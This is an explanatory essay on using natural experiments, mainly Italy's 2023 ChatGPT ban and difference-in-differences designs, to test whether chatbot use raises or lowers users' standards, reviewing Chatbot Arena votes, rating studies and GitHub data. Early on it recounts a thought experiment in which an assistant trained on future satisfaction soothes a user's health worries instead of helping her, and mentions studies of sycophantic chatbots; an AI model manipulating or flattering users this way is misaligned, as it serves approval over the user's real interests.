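# Natural experiments on chatbot users' standards: bans, outages and staggered launches

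## The question and the difference-in-differences comparison

Do people who use AI assistants come to accept worse work, or do they start to demand better? A person who works with ChatGPT or Claude decides many times a day whether something is good enough, such as an answer from the assistant, a draft of their own, or a colleague's code. Their standard for a given kind of work is the lowest quality they will accept. Assistants could lower that standard, because passable work now takes so little effort to get that people stop asking for more. They could also raise it, because people who see quick, fluent answers every day may lose patience with anything weaker. Either change counts as standard drift if using assistants caused it.

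One way to find out is through a natural experiment, in which an event outside people's control changes access to something for some people but not others, and researchers compare the two groups. With chatbots, the event may be a ban, an outage, or a launch that reaches one country before another.

Whether users' standards drift up or down matters because developers treat users' satisfaction as a sign that an assistant works. Satisfaction depends on both the quality people get and the quality they require, so it can rise because they require less. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it is rewarded more for soothing her worries about her health than for nagging her about her diet. Alice ends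 up eating badly but sincerely satisfied. This is a thought experiment about an incentive, not evidence that any real assistant has had this effect.

There is some field evidence that users can approve of conversations that don't benefit them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, and finds that users favourably rate those with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. But the ratings capture only one moment, so they can't show whether using a chatbot lowered users' standards or whether those standards were always this low.

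### Why simple comparisons fail

Self-selection complicates comparisons between chatbot users and non-users. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Code* that the decision to adopt a chatbot may be correlated with skill, motivation or the demands of a project. If users accepted rougher drafts than non-users, that might only be because careless writers were quicker to adopt chatbots.

Comparing long-standing users with newer ones has the same problem, and it also leaves out early users who quit. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, found in its *Learning curves* report that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude itself, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often within the same narrowly defined task. The most demanding users may well be the ones who quit, in which case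 those who stayed would look easy to please even if nobody's standards had changed.

Following the same people over time removes the fixed differences between them, but other things can change during that time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the sessions went on. A researcher who looked at only one condition could have attributed this change to its particular treatment. Outside a study, the product and the tasks change as well. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve all its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy. Falling standards for code could explain this pattern,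 but so could justified trust, a better product or a different mix of tasks.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) took 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and may reject both. To hold the models constant, they kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters also rejected both answers more often over time, and controlling for the kind of question barely changed the figure. This is good evidence that voters became harder to please, but the cause is less clear. Every voter lived through the same months of new models and press coverage, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters'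 own use of assistants may be the cause, but showing this requires a comparison with people who lived through the same months and used assistants less.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same requirement a formal rule for AI systems. It measures a shift in someone's preferences as the distance from a reference path, the way those preferences might have developed otherwise. An experiment can supply that path. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with flattering chatbots, after which users reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. The chatbots may have raised users' standards for friends and family, or the interactions themselves may have got worse, and satisfaction alone cannot show which happened.

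Experiments are also short compared with the habits in question. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. They suggest looking at changes in policy and in the products, which alter the exposure of whole populations.

### Events that change access

The events differ mainly in how long they last and whether they remove or add access. A ban removes access for weeks; Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT lasted four. An outage removes it for minutes or hours. A staggered launch gives people in one country an assistant before people in another. In each case someone other than the user decides who has access and when. Bonabi and colleagues see this as the advantage of studying a sudden loss rather than gradual adoption, because the loss reaches users on the same day, however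 eager or skilled they are.

The standard way to analyse such an event is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. It takes the change over time in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Suppose researchers show people in two countries a fixed set of AI answers, before and during a chatbot ban in one country, and record the share of answers that people reject as not good enough. Because the answers stay the same, a newer model cannot explain a change in the share rejected.

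| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with the ban | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Comparison country | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 points |

Rejections fell by 3 points in the first row. They rose by 1 point in the comparison country, so without the ban the affected country would presumably have reached 21%. It reached 17%, which gives an estimate of −4 points. People rejected less after losing the assistant, which suggests that using it had kept their standard up, as long as nothing else about the loss made them more lenient. An estimate of +4 would suggest that using it had lowered their standard. For a launch the signs reverse, because people gain access instead of losing it.

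With more people and more periods, researchers usually get the same number from a regression. In the notation of Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, slightly adapted, it reads:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the share of the fixed answers that person $i$ rejects in period $t$. The unit fixed effect $\alpha_i$ is that person's constant level of strictness. The time fixed effect $\phi_t$ captures whatever moves everyone alike in period $t$, such as a new model in the news. $D_i$ equals 1 for people in the country with the ban and 0 for the others, and $Post_t$ equals 1 once the ban has begun, so their product is 1 only for affected people during the ban. The coefficient on that product, $\beta$, is the effect of the ban. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else that varies across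 people and periods. In the table, $\phi$ rises by 1 and $\beta$ is −4, so the affected country goes from 20 to 17. With two groups and two periods, and everyone measured twice, least squares gives exactly the same estimate as subtracting by hand. The regression is mostly more convenient, especially for getting standard errors.

The equation fits an event that begins once and stays in force. But a ban ends, and people who have been through one are not in the same position afterwards as people who never had one. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for treatments that switch on and off, some of which assume that past treatment has no effect on later outcomes. That assumption is hard to justify here, because any drift in users' standards that outlasts the treatment would violate it.

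### What the comparison assumes

The subtraction gives the effect of the ban only if the affected country would otherwise have changed as the comparison country did. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The two countries can start at different levels. If the comparison country had gone from 30% to 31%, the estimate would still be −4. But the assumption fails if their changes differ for reasons unrelated to the ban, for example because university exams fall in those weeks in only one country, or because a new rival assistant catches on faster there. The changes must also match in percentage points, not just in proportion. If strictness would have grown by a twentieth in both countries without the ban, a comparison country starting at 30% would reach 31.5%, and the estimate would be −4.5 when the true effect was −4. Researchers can test the assumption only indirectly, because nobody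 can observe the affected country without its ban.

A second condition is that people did not react before the event. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the estimate otherwise mixes the effect of interest with an effect of anticipation. If people in the affected country had heard about the ban and started using the chatbot less, so that their figure had already fallen from 20% to 19% by the first measurement, the table would give −3 instead of −4. People have time to react early to a launch with a published date, but not to an unannounced outage.

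The event must not affect the comparison group either. Such spillovers are a serious worry with assistants because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, people who don't use AI can still be exposed to it. A French programmer who reviews Italian code may see different code once Italians lose ChatGPT, and may adjust what they accept. The ban has then changed the comparison group too, and the subtraction removes part of the effect.

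Finally, the event has to change how much people use assistants. People in the affected country could still reach a blocked service through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or they could switch immediately to a rival chatbot. If everyone did one or the other, we couldn't tell from an estimate of zero whether using assistants affects people's standards.

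### Access and use

Access is whether a person can reach an assistant, and exposure is how much they use one. The −4 points in the table are the effect of access, averaged over everyone in the affected country, whether or not they used an assistant. Many of those people may have had little to lose. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 20–21% of the college-educated and 8% of the others used it daily. Some people with a lot to lose will also get round the block, which makes the average effect smaller still.

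To estimate the effect of use from the effect of access, researchers divide the access effect by the exposure gap, which is the difference in actual use that the event produces between the two groups. Suppose the share of people using an assistant falls from 40% to 15% in the country with the ban and stays at 40% in the other. The exposure gap is 25 percentage points, so the access effect of −4 points becomes −4 / 0.25 = −16 points for each person who stopped because of the ban.

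Picchetti (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, sets out when this division is legitimate. He sorts people by what they would do with and without the policy. If going without an assistant counts as the treatment, his groups look like this during a ban:

| Group | Before | Same weeks, no ban | Same weeks, ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliers | use | use | do not use |
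| Never-takers | use | use | use, for example through a VPN |
| Always-takers | do not use | do not use | do not use |
| Switchers | use | do not use | do not use |

The division recovers the effect on compliers if four conditions hold. The ban must change standards only through people's own chatbot use, and trends must be parallel. Among always-takers, the effect of going without the chatbot must be stable over time, or any change in it must be unrelated to where the ban fell. If switchers, who would have stopped anyway, are more common in one country, they must respond the same way as compliers.

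The table has no row for people who start using an assistant during those weeks. Picchetti's framework rules them out, which is a strong assumption for a product whose use is growing fast. Restricting the sample to people who already used an assistant removes both these new users and the always-takers. In the invented example, if non-users were unaffected, the access effect among the remaining 40% would be −10 points and the exposure gap 62.5 points, so the ratio would again be −16.

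Counting people as either users or non-users is crude. Someone who went from fifty questions a day to five still counts as a user. If that person's standard moved too, the division attributes that change to the people who stopped altogether and overstates the effect of stopping. The −16 also leaves out anyone who kept using an assistant through a VPN, probably including many of the heaviest users, whose standards assistants had the most opportunity to change.

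## Measuring users' standards

The measure in the worked example of a ban was how often people reject AI answers, which covers only one of the standards that assistants might change. People also have standards for their own finished work and for what they get from other people, such as a colleague's report or a friend's companionship. These standards can change independently. For example, a student might reject most of a chatbot's drafts and still hand in weaker essays than a year ago.

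One student in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, knew that a chatbot could produce something fast but would not trust the result to earn a good grade "unless I've gone through it myself". This student had a lower standard for a draft than for work to hand in.

Users' standards for other people may rise in some cases and fall in others. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of those who discussed their expectations of human partners said these had risen, sometimes unrealistically. One participant described treating the chatbot Grok as a perfect model and noticing people's faults more easily by comparison. Another said that, after an ideal relationship with an AI companion, she could probably accept an arranged marriage without love. She needed less from a husband because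 the companion already met some of those needs. Recollections from 16 people show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is.

People's behaviour towards others is harder to interpret than what they say about it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) points out that time with a companion may leave less time for human contact. Someone who sees friends less often may be busy with the chatbot without having become harder to please.

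### The threshold model

Chen and colleagues, who studied votes on Chatbot Arena, start from a simple model of a verdict. A voter sees two answers, whose quality as the voter perceives it is $q_a$ and $q_b$. The voter's standard is the threshold $r$. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

that is, when even the better one falls short. Otherwise the voter prefers the better one.

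Researchers see only the vote, which can change for more than one reason. Suppose someone judges five pairs of answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and accepts any answer that scores at least 50. The table shows the perceived quality of the better answer in each pair (all numbers are invented).

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Threshold | Both rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
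| At the start | 45 | 54 | 63 | 71 | 80 | 50 | 20% |
| Higher threshold | 45 | 54 | 63 | 71 | 80 | 56 | 40% |
| Closer reading | 39 | 48 | 57 | 65 | 74 | 50 | 40% |
| Harder questions | 39 | 48 | 57 | 65 | 74 | 50 | 40% |

At the start, the voter rejects only the first pair. The second pair also fails if the threshold rises to 56, if the voter reads more closely and notices flaws that take 6 points off every answer, or if the questions get harder and the answers become 6 points worse. The rejection rate doubles in all three cases, but the voter's standard changes only when the threshold rises. Chen and colleagues also call a voter who reads more closely "pickier", which is reasonable for their purposes but broader than the definition of a standard used here.

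Showing people exactly the same questions and answers each time rules out harder questions as an explanation, but users may still be reading more closely.

### The Chatbot Arena study

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own questions, and the site picks two models to answer each one. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or click "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. Chen and colleagues call a model frozen if its version never changed. The frozen models were either dated releases such as gpt-4-0314 or open models whose weights (the numbers that define a model) anyone can download. Pairs of frozen models received 1,260,967 blind votes.

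For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large compared with the average share of 17.1%. By August 2024 the share was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level. This last figure combines many short series, because half of the votes concerned pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less. But fourteen pairs drew at least fifty votes in each of two periods (May to October 2023 and February to August 2024). All fourteen had a larger share of "both are bad" votes in the later period, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so this simple comparison gives a rise of roughly 1.5 points a month.

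The rise in rejections was not just due to careless voting. When voters chose a winner, they chose the model with the better overall record about two-thirds of the time. This share had no trend between January and August 2024, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. Random clicking would have pushed the share towards one half. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points, but those months had few votes and few models. Harder questions could also explain the rise in rejections without changing the share, since they could make both answers worse by similar amounts.

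Chen and colleagues therefore re-estimated the trend in many subsets of the votes. The table gives some of the results. The standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Easy English questions with a single exchange | 1.30 | 0.17 |
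| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the site | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the site | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

**Questions.** The voting log has labels for each question's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven aspects of its difficulty. A language model assigned the difficulty labels by the same written criteria for the whole period. Controlling for these labels and the length of the conversation only lowers the estimate from 1.71 to 1.57. But the log doesn't contain the questions, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical ones. They calculated that unrecorded differences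 between questions would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, if questions can explain very little of the variation in votes. If questions can explain more of it, the figure is 2.7 times. Even that is a lot, but it is possible, since only seven yes-or-no labels measure a question's difficulty.

**Models and site.** A frozen model can still behave differently if its host changes its instructions or limits the length of its answers. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed a strict test for stable answer length. Among those 8, the rise is still clear but about a third smaller than the main estimate. Arena's developers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, and rejections also rose between those changes. Across all the checks, the direction of the trend looks much more certain than its size.

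Individual voters became harsher, even on the same pair of models, so the change can't be due only to demanding people replacing lenient ones. New voters also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they first voted. Their experience on Arena can't explain this, because they had no recorded votes there yet. Either something had already made them stricter elsewhere, or the site was attracting a different kind of person.

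One test comes close to an experiment on exposure, because the site chooses which models voters see. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, as they should have been if a single impressive answer raised their standards. The estimated effect is −0.11 points for every 100 points of the previous model's rating, with a standard error of 0.09. When each voter is compared only with themselves, they are slightly milder after a strong model. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that standards adapt slowly, over months of experience rather than after a single encounter. The data also fit the possibility that exposure to better models was never the cause.

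Verdicts on nearly all the models shifted together, whatever the cause. Seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most votes over at least four months had a significant rise in rejections on pairs that included them. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated a common monthly shift from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting this shift reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

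### What the rise in rejections leaves open

Arena's voters volunteered to compare chatbots, so they were probably more interested in AI than most users. The log identifies them by their internet (IP) address, which can cover a whole household or office, and one person may vote from several addresses. The tests of the "same voter" therefore track connections more reliably than they track people. The votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading, as in the invented table.

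The log's most serious gap is that it doesn't record how much each voter used assistants, so researchers cannot use it to compare people with more and less exposure. They cannot use the average quality of the models on Arena instead, because it rose almost linearly over time and its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

Voters complained more about the same models over time. For AI answers, this counts against the simple version of the worry that assistants lower people's standards, in which people get used to mediocre text and stop complaining. It does not show that using assistants raises standards. Heavy use could lower rejections by half a point a month while publicity about better models raises them by 2.2 points, and the net rise would still be close to 1.7 points.

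Arena users can also reject an answer without having to try again or do the task themselves, as they would at work. People may reasonably accept more answers when retrying takes more time or effort.

The Arena votes are weak evidence about the standards people apply to their own work. A voter compares a chatbot's answer with what other chatbots can do, and can do so without writing any more carefully. As people expect more from the assistant, their standards for their own work might even fall, if they leave more of the work to it and check less of the result. A better measure would ask people about a particular piece of their own work. The questionnaire in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) asks whether the writer would be comfortable having this exact essay graded. Even so, a "no" could mean that the essay is too weak, or that the writer feels uneasy about taking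 credit for AI text.

### Ratings of fixed items

Asking people to rate the same items again later could reveal a change in their standards. Speech synthesis researchers have tried this with computer-generated voices, which listeners score from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had new listeners rate old competition entries, along with some recordings of natural speech. Within each competition, the new average scores correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher, so systems that had done well still did well. But the overall level of the scores changed, in some competitions by around three quarters of a point.

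Much of the movement in these scores can come from which other systems are in the test, rather than from changing standards. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) tested older speech synthesis systems alongside four newer ones. The three older systems ranked in the same order as before but scored a full point lower than they originally had, as Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) note in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. When Cooper and Yamagishi removed the worst systems in their own experiments, one of the remaining systems dropped by 1.28 points. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so a mediocre system gets the lowest score if there are no terrible ones in the test.

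This raises a doubt about Arena. The models there kept improving, so an unchanged pair ranked steadily lower among those voters saw. Some voters may have called an answer "bad" because better ones now existed, even though they would still have used it. The test of the previous comparison covers only one encounter, so it doesn't rule this out.

The share of poor items can also affect people's judgements. In studies where observers look for something rare, such as cancerous cells among healthy ones, they usually become more reluctant to report it. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes research that found the opposite, with observers counting more borderline cases as the real ones became rare. The direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*,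 a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the difference in how common the targets are. Judging an essay is quite unlike spotting a cell, so chatbot users may well behave differently. If they do behave similarly, rarer errors could make them overlook mistakes or complain about trivial ones.

A study of a ban should keep the whole set of answers the same each time people rate them, including the share of bad ones, and not just repeat a few old answers among new ones. It should also ask people whether they would use the answer as it stands, because asking "how good is this?" encourages them to compare it with everything else they have seen.

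### Edits, retries and checking

Records of what people do with an answer avoid the problems of rating scales. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that users' standards have fallen when they ask for fewer retries and edit less before accepting an answer. In the study, 180 people considered an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to happen within one. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences.

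Those participants accepted 60% of the plans unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. For plans with a planted mistake, the figures were 52% and 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 in the other group, and reported more satisfaction. The plans fitted their preferences better, which raised perceived quality, and they also looked less closely. There is no reason to think that two short questions lowered anyone's standard.

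The same experiment suggests a way to separate how closely people read from their threshold for accepting text. Zheng and colleagues later explained each planted mistake to participants and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they reported noticing the mistake and in 92% of those where they had not noticed it. The share who notice a mistake measures scrutiny, while the share who accept the text after noticing it is much closer to a measure of their standards.

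Participants noticed the mistake in 50% of cases without the clarifying questions and in 40% with them. If both groups accepted 24% of faulty paragraphs after noticing the mistake and 92% otherwise, they would accept about 58% and 65% overall, close to the actual 57% and 66%. By this rough calculation, less noticing can account for nearly all of the difference in acceptance, with no change in the threshold, although neither the difference in noticing nor the difference in acceptance is statistically significant. The noticing rates also rely on participants' memories, and those who said they had noticed a mistake had named it in their requests for changes only 72% of the time. People who notice mistakes may also be stricter to begin with.

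Edits are an even weaker measure of how carefully someone judged. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) found that some students accepted an AI suggestion because they had considered it and thought it met their needs. One student wanted to try the suggestions out before deciding whether they were any good. A log would record an unedited suggestion the same way whether or not the student had thought about it.

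Checking effort is easier to define, and there is some evidence that people check little. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on cited sources less than 25% of the time on each of several chatbots. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos over three rounds. By the last round, 10% fewer watched the relevant part of a short video before answering, and 15% more went straight to the AI.

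According to Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users in real conversations with Claude were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a working program, than when it didn't. They were also 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. One explanation Anthropic offers is that polished work doesn't seem to need questioning. Another possibility is that people check such work elsewhere, since someone who runs a program has less need to ask Claude how it works.

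In the threshold model, less checking doesn't change the standard $r$ but raises the perceived quality $q$, because flaws that nobody finds don't count against an answer. People accept worse work whether they lower their standard or check less, so checking effort is worth measuring. But it isn't a measure of the standard, and people may reasonably check less when an assistant has become more reliable.

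### Satisfaction scores and merge rates

A satisfaction score can stay flat for years while the quality people get and the quality they require both rise, so a developer who tracks only that score would miss both changes. This seems to have happened on Arena as a whole. By their ratings, the models of August 2024 would score about 78% against those of May 2023, where 50% means equal strength. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models, including new ones, was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

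The same ambiguity affects surveys of users at work. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) twice surveyed users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and found no significant change in how they rated the quality of its output. Perhaps neither the product nor the users' standards changed much, or perhaps both did. Users can also give high scores while checking very little. In the study of cited sources, satisfaction was mostly above 4.0, even for some systems whose references were less accurate.

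To measure programmers' standards, researchers often use the merge rate of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers decide whether to merge. Their decision reflects their own standards, while the author's standards show mainly in what the author submits. The merge rate would fall if assistants made authors less demanding and maintainers stayed the same, but it would also fall if only the maintainers became stricter.

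Maintainers vary widely in what they accept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes written by coding agents (AI systems that write and submit code largely on their own). Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Differences in the code may explain some of this gap, but much of it probably depends on whether maintainers welcome agents at all.

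Many pull requests are rejected for reasons that have little to do with anyone's standards. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which most rejected pull requests from AI agents had failed automatic tests, duplicated other work or lost their reviewer's attention. Merge rates from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT may also reflect factors other than users' standards.

### Ratings that change after the fact

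All these measures also depend on when researchers take them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice, first right after a conversation on a topic such as homework, shopping or travel, and again when they open an email that seems related to it. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

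Participants changed their ratings of trust in 40 of the 71 conversations and lowered them in 32 of those. The average change over all 71 was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = .045). This is weak evidence of a general decline, since it comes from eight people and trust was the only one of five qualities with a significant change. Ratings of relevance changed even more often, in 54 conversations, but 18 of those changes were upward.

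The reasons people gave are more informative than the averages. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another read several papers on the subject of an answer and rated it higher afterwards. Both had learned more about the quality of the answer, so in the model $q$ changed, while $r$ may well have stayed the same.

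Differences in when people rate answers could easily mislead a study of a ban. Suppose people who lose access rate their last answers several days later, after they have had time to try them out, while people in the comparison country rate theirs immediately. The first group's ratings would probably be lower, and the ban would seem to have made them stricter. Researchers can prevent this by using the same delay in both countries, or by using prepared answers whose success or failure nobody learns during the study.

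Repeated surveys may also change how participants judge a chatbot. One participant said that the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and that this had made her more critical. Asking a panel about quality every week might therefore cause some of the drift that the panel is supposed to measure. Difference-in-differences removes this effect if people in both countries answer equally often and the questions affect people who have lost their chatbot in the same way as people who still have one.

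## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT overnight and regained it four weeks later. Researchers mainly studied the ban's effect on productivity, but they also recorded how often other people merged programmers' code, which has some connection to standards. Their results conflict, partly because they measured output differently and partly because countries can differ in many other ways in a given week.

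### The order, the block and the return

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, confirmed that it could also have exposed names, email addresses and some payment card details. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation. According to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for training its models on those data. It also suspected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

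On 30 March the authority's president issued an urgent order that provisionally limited OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy but did not bind users. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy. The authority announced the order on Friday 31 March. Researchers date the block to that day or to 1 April, but the difference matters little because the first working day without ChatGPT was Monday 3 April.

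The authority and OpenAI's managers met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they were users
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or deleted
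- show the notice to new users before they registered and to existing users when they returned
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", instead of a contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data
- let users opt out of such training
- ask everyone in Italy for their age

The other two conditions, a plan for verifying ages and an information campaign, had later deadlines. The authority would suspend its order as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT came back the same day (news agency ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023; law firm Lewis Silkin, 2023).

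The start of this ban makes a better natural experiment than its end. Hardly anyone could have prepared for the start, because the order was urgent and took effect on receipt. But from 11 April the conditions for lifting the ban were public and had a deadline, so anyone following the case could guess that ChatGPT might be back within three weeks. A programmer who expected this could put off some work until then, which would exaggerate both the loss during the ban and the recovery afterwards. The start also has a drawback, because Italians received an official warning about the chatbot at the same time as they lost access to it. The Garante's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the press release that announced the order, mentioned that ChatGPT's information does not always match the facts.

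### What Italians could use instead

How much Italians lost during the ban depends on what else they could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) write in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, both launched a few weeks earlier, were still accessible. They give no source, and the claim appears to be wrong. Bonabi and colleagues, who also studied the ban, checked the release dates against news reports from the time. Bard reached the European Union on 13 July 2023, and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. Italians could have used either chatbot during the ban only by appearing to be in another country, which would also have let them keep using ChatGPT.

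By contrast, Bonabi and colleagues overstate the lack of alternatives when they conclude that no other general-purpose chatbot was available. Neither they nor Kreitmeir and Raschky discuss Bing Chat, which Microsoft had launched in February 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model, so anyone in Italy who switched to it lost very little.

Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which the ban didn't affect. At the time it could only suggest code as they typed, not hold a conversation, and unlike ChatGPT's basic version it cost money. To test whether programmers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. If many people had switched, output should have fallen less in the supported languages. It fell by 5.2% there and by 8.5% elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and conclude that there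 was no substantial switching. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction that switching would produce, so the test can't rule out moderate switching.

### Releases in the first two days

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and work on it together. It keeps a public, time-stamped record of activity in open projects, and many users state where they live, so researchers can compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere. The record doesn't show who used ChatGPT, so studies based on it estimate the effect of having access to ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much its use differed between the two groups.

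Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, on 20 April 2023, while the ban was still in force. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred outcome was whether a user published a release on a given day. A release is a version of a program packaged for others to download and use. Publishing one usually means someone has judged the program ready, so it is the closest outcome in these studies to a decision about standards.

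The study compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it began. Among users who listed an organisation on their profile, such as an employer, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (standard error 0.5). The average was 2.4%, so this was a drop of roughly half. In the next three working days of the study, the estimate was −0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

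Kreitmeir and Raschky summarise this as a fall in output of around 50%. But that figure applies only to releases, and they found no clear effect on total activity or on their broader measures of output. Releases are also rare. About 960 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so a fall of 1.2 points over two days means about 23 fewer occasions when one of them published a release. Among users who listed none, the estimate was −0.3 points, again with a standard error of 0.5. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so there is little reason to think the ban affected only users who listed an organisation.

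Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time looking for ways to bypass the ban. Programmers would also have released later if they were stuck on a bug without ChatGPT or had become stricter about what was ready. If they had only postponed releases by a day or two, an unusually large number should have followed soon afterwards, but there was no sign of this in the next three working days.

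### More activity among newer users

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper in 2024 with a larger one. It covers 36,358 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and compares the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. Its main measure of output is whether a user did any of several things on a given day, such as saving changes to code, closing a pull request or publishing a release. It doesn't report releases separately, so in it Kreitmeir and Raschky neither confirm nor withdraw their earlier result.

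The chance of any output rose by 0.6 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, compared with an average of 23%, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. For all users together, the only significant effect was that they closed fewer issues (bug reports or feature requests).

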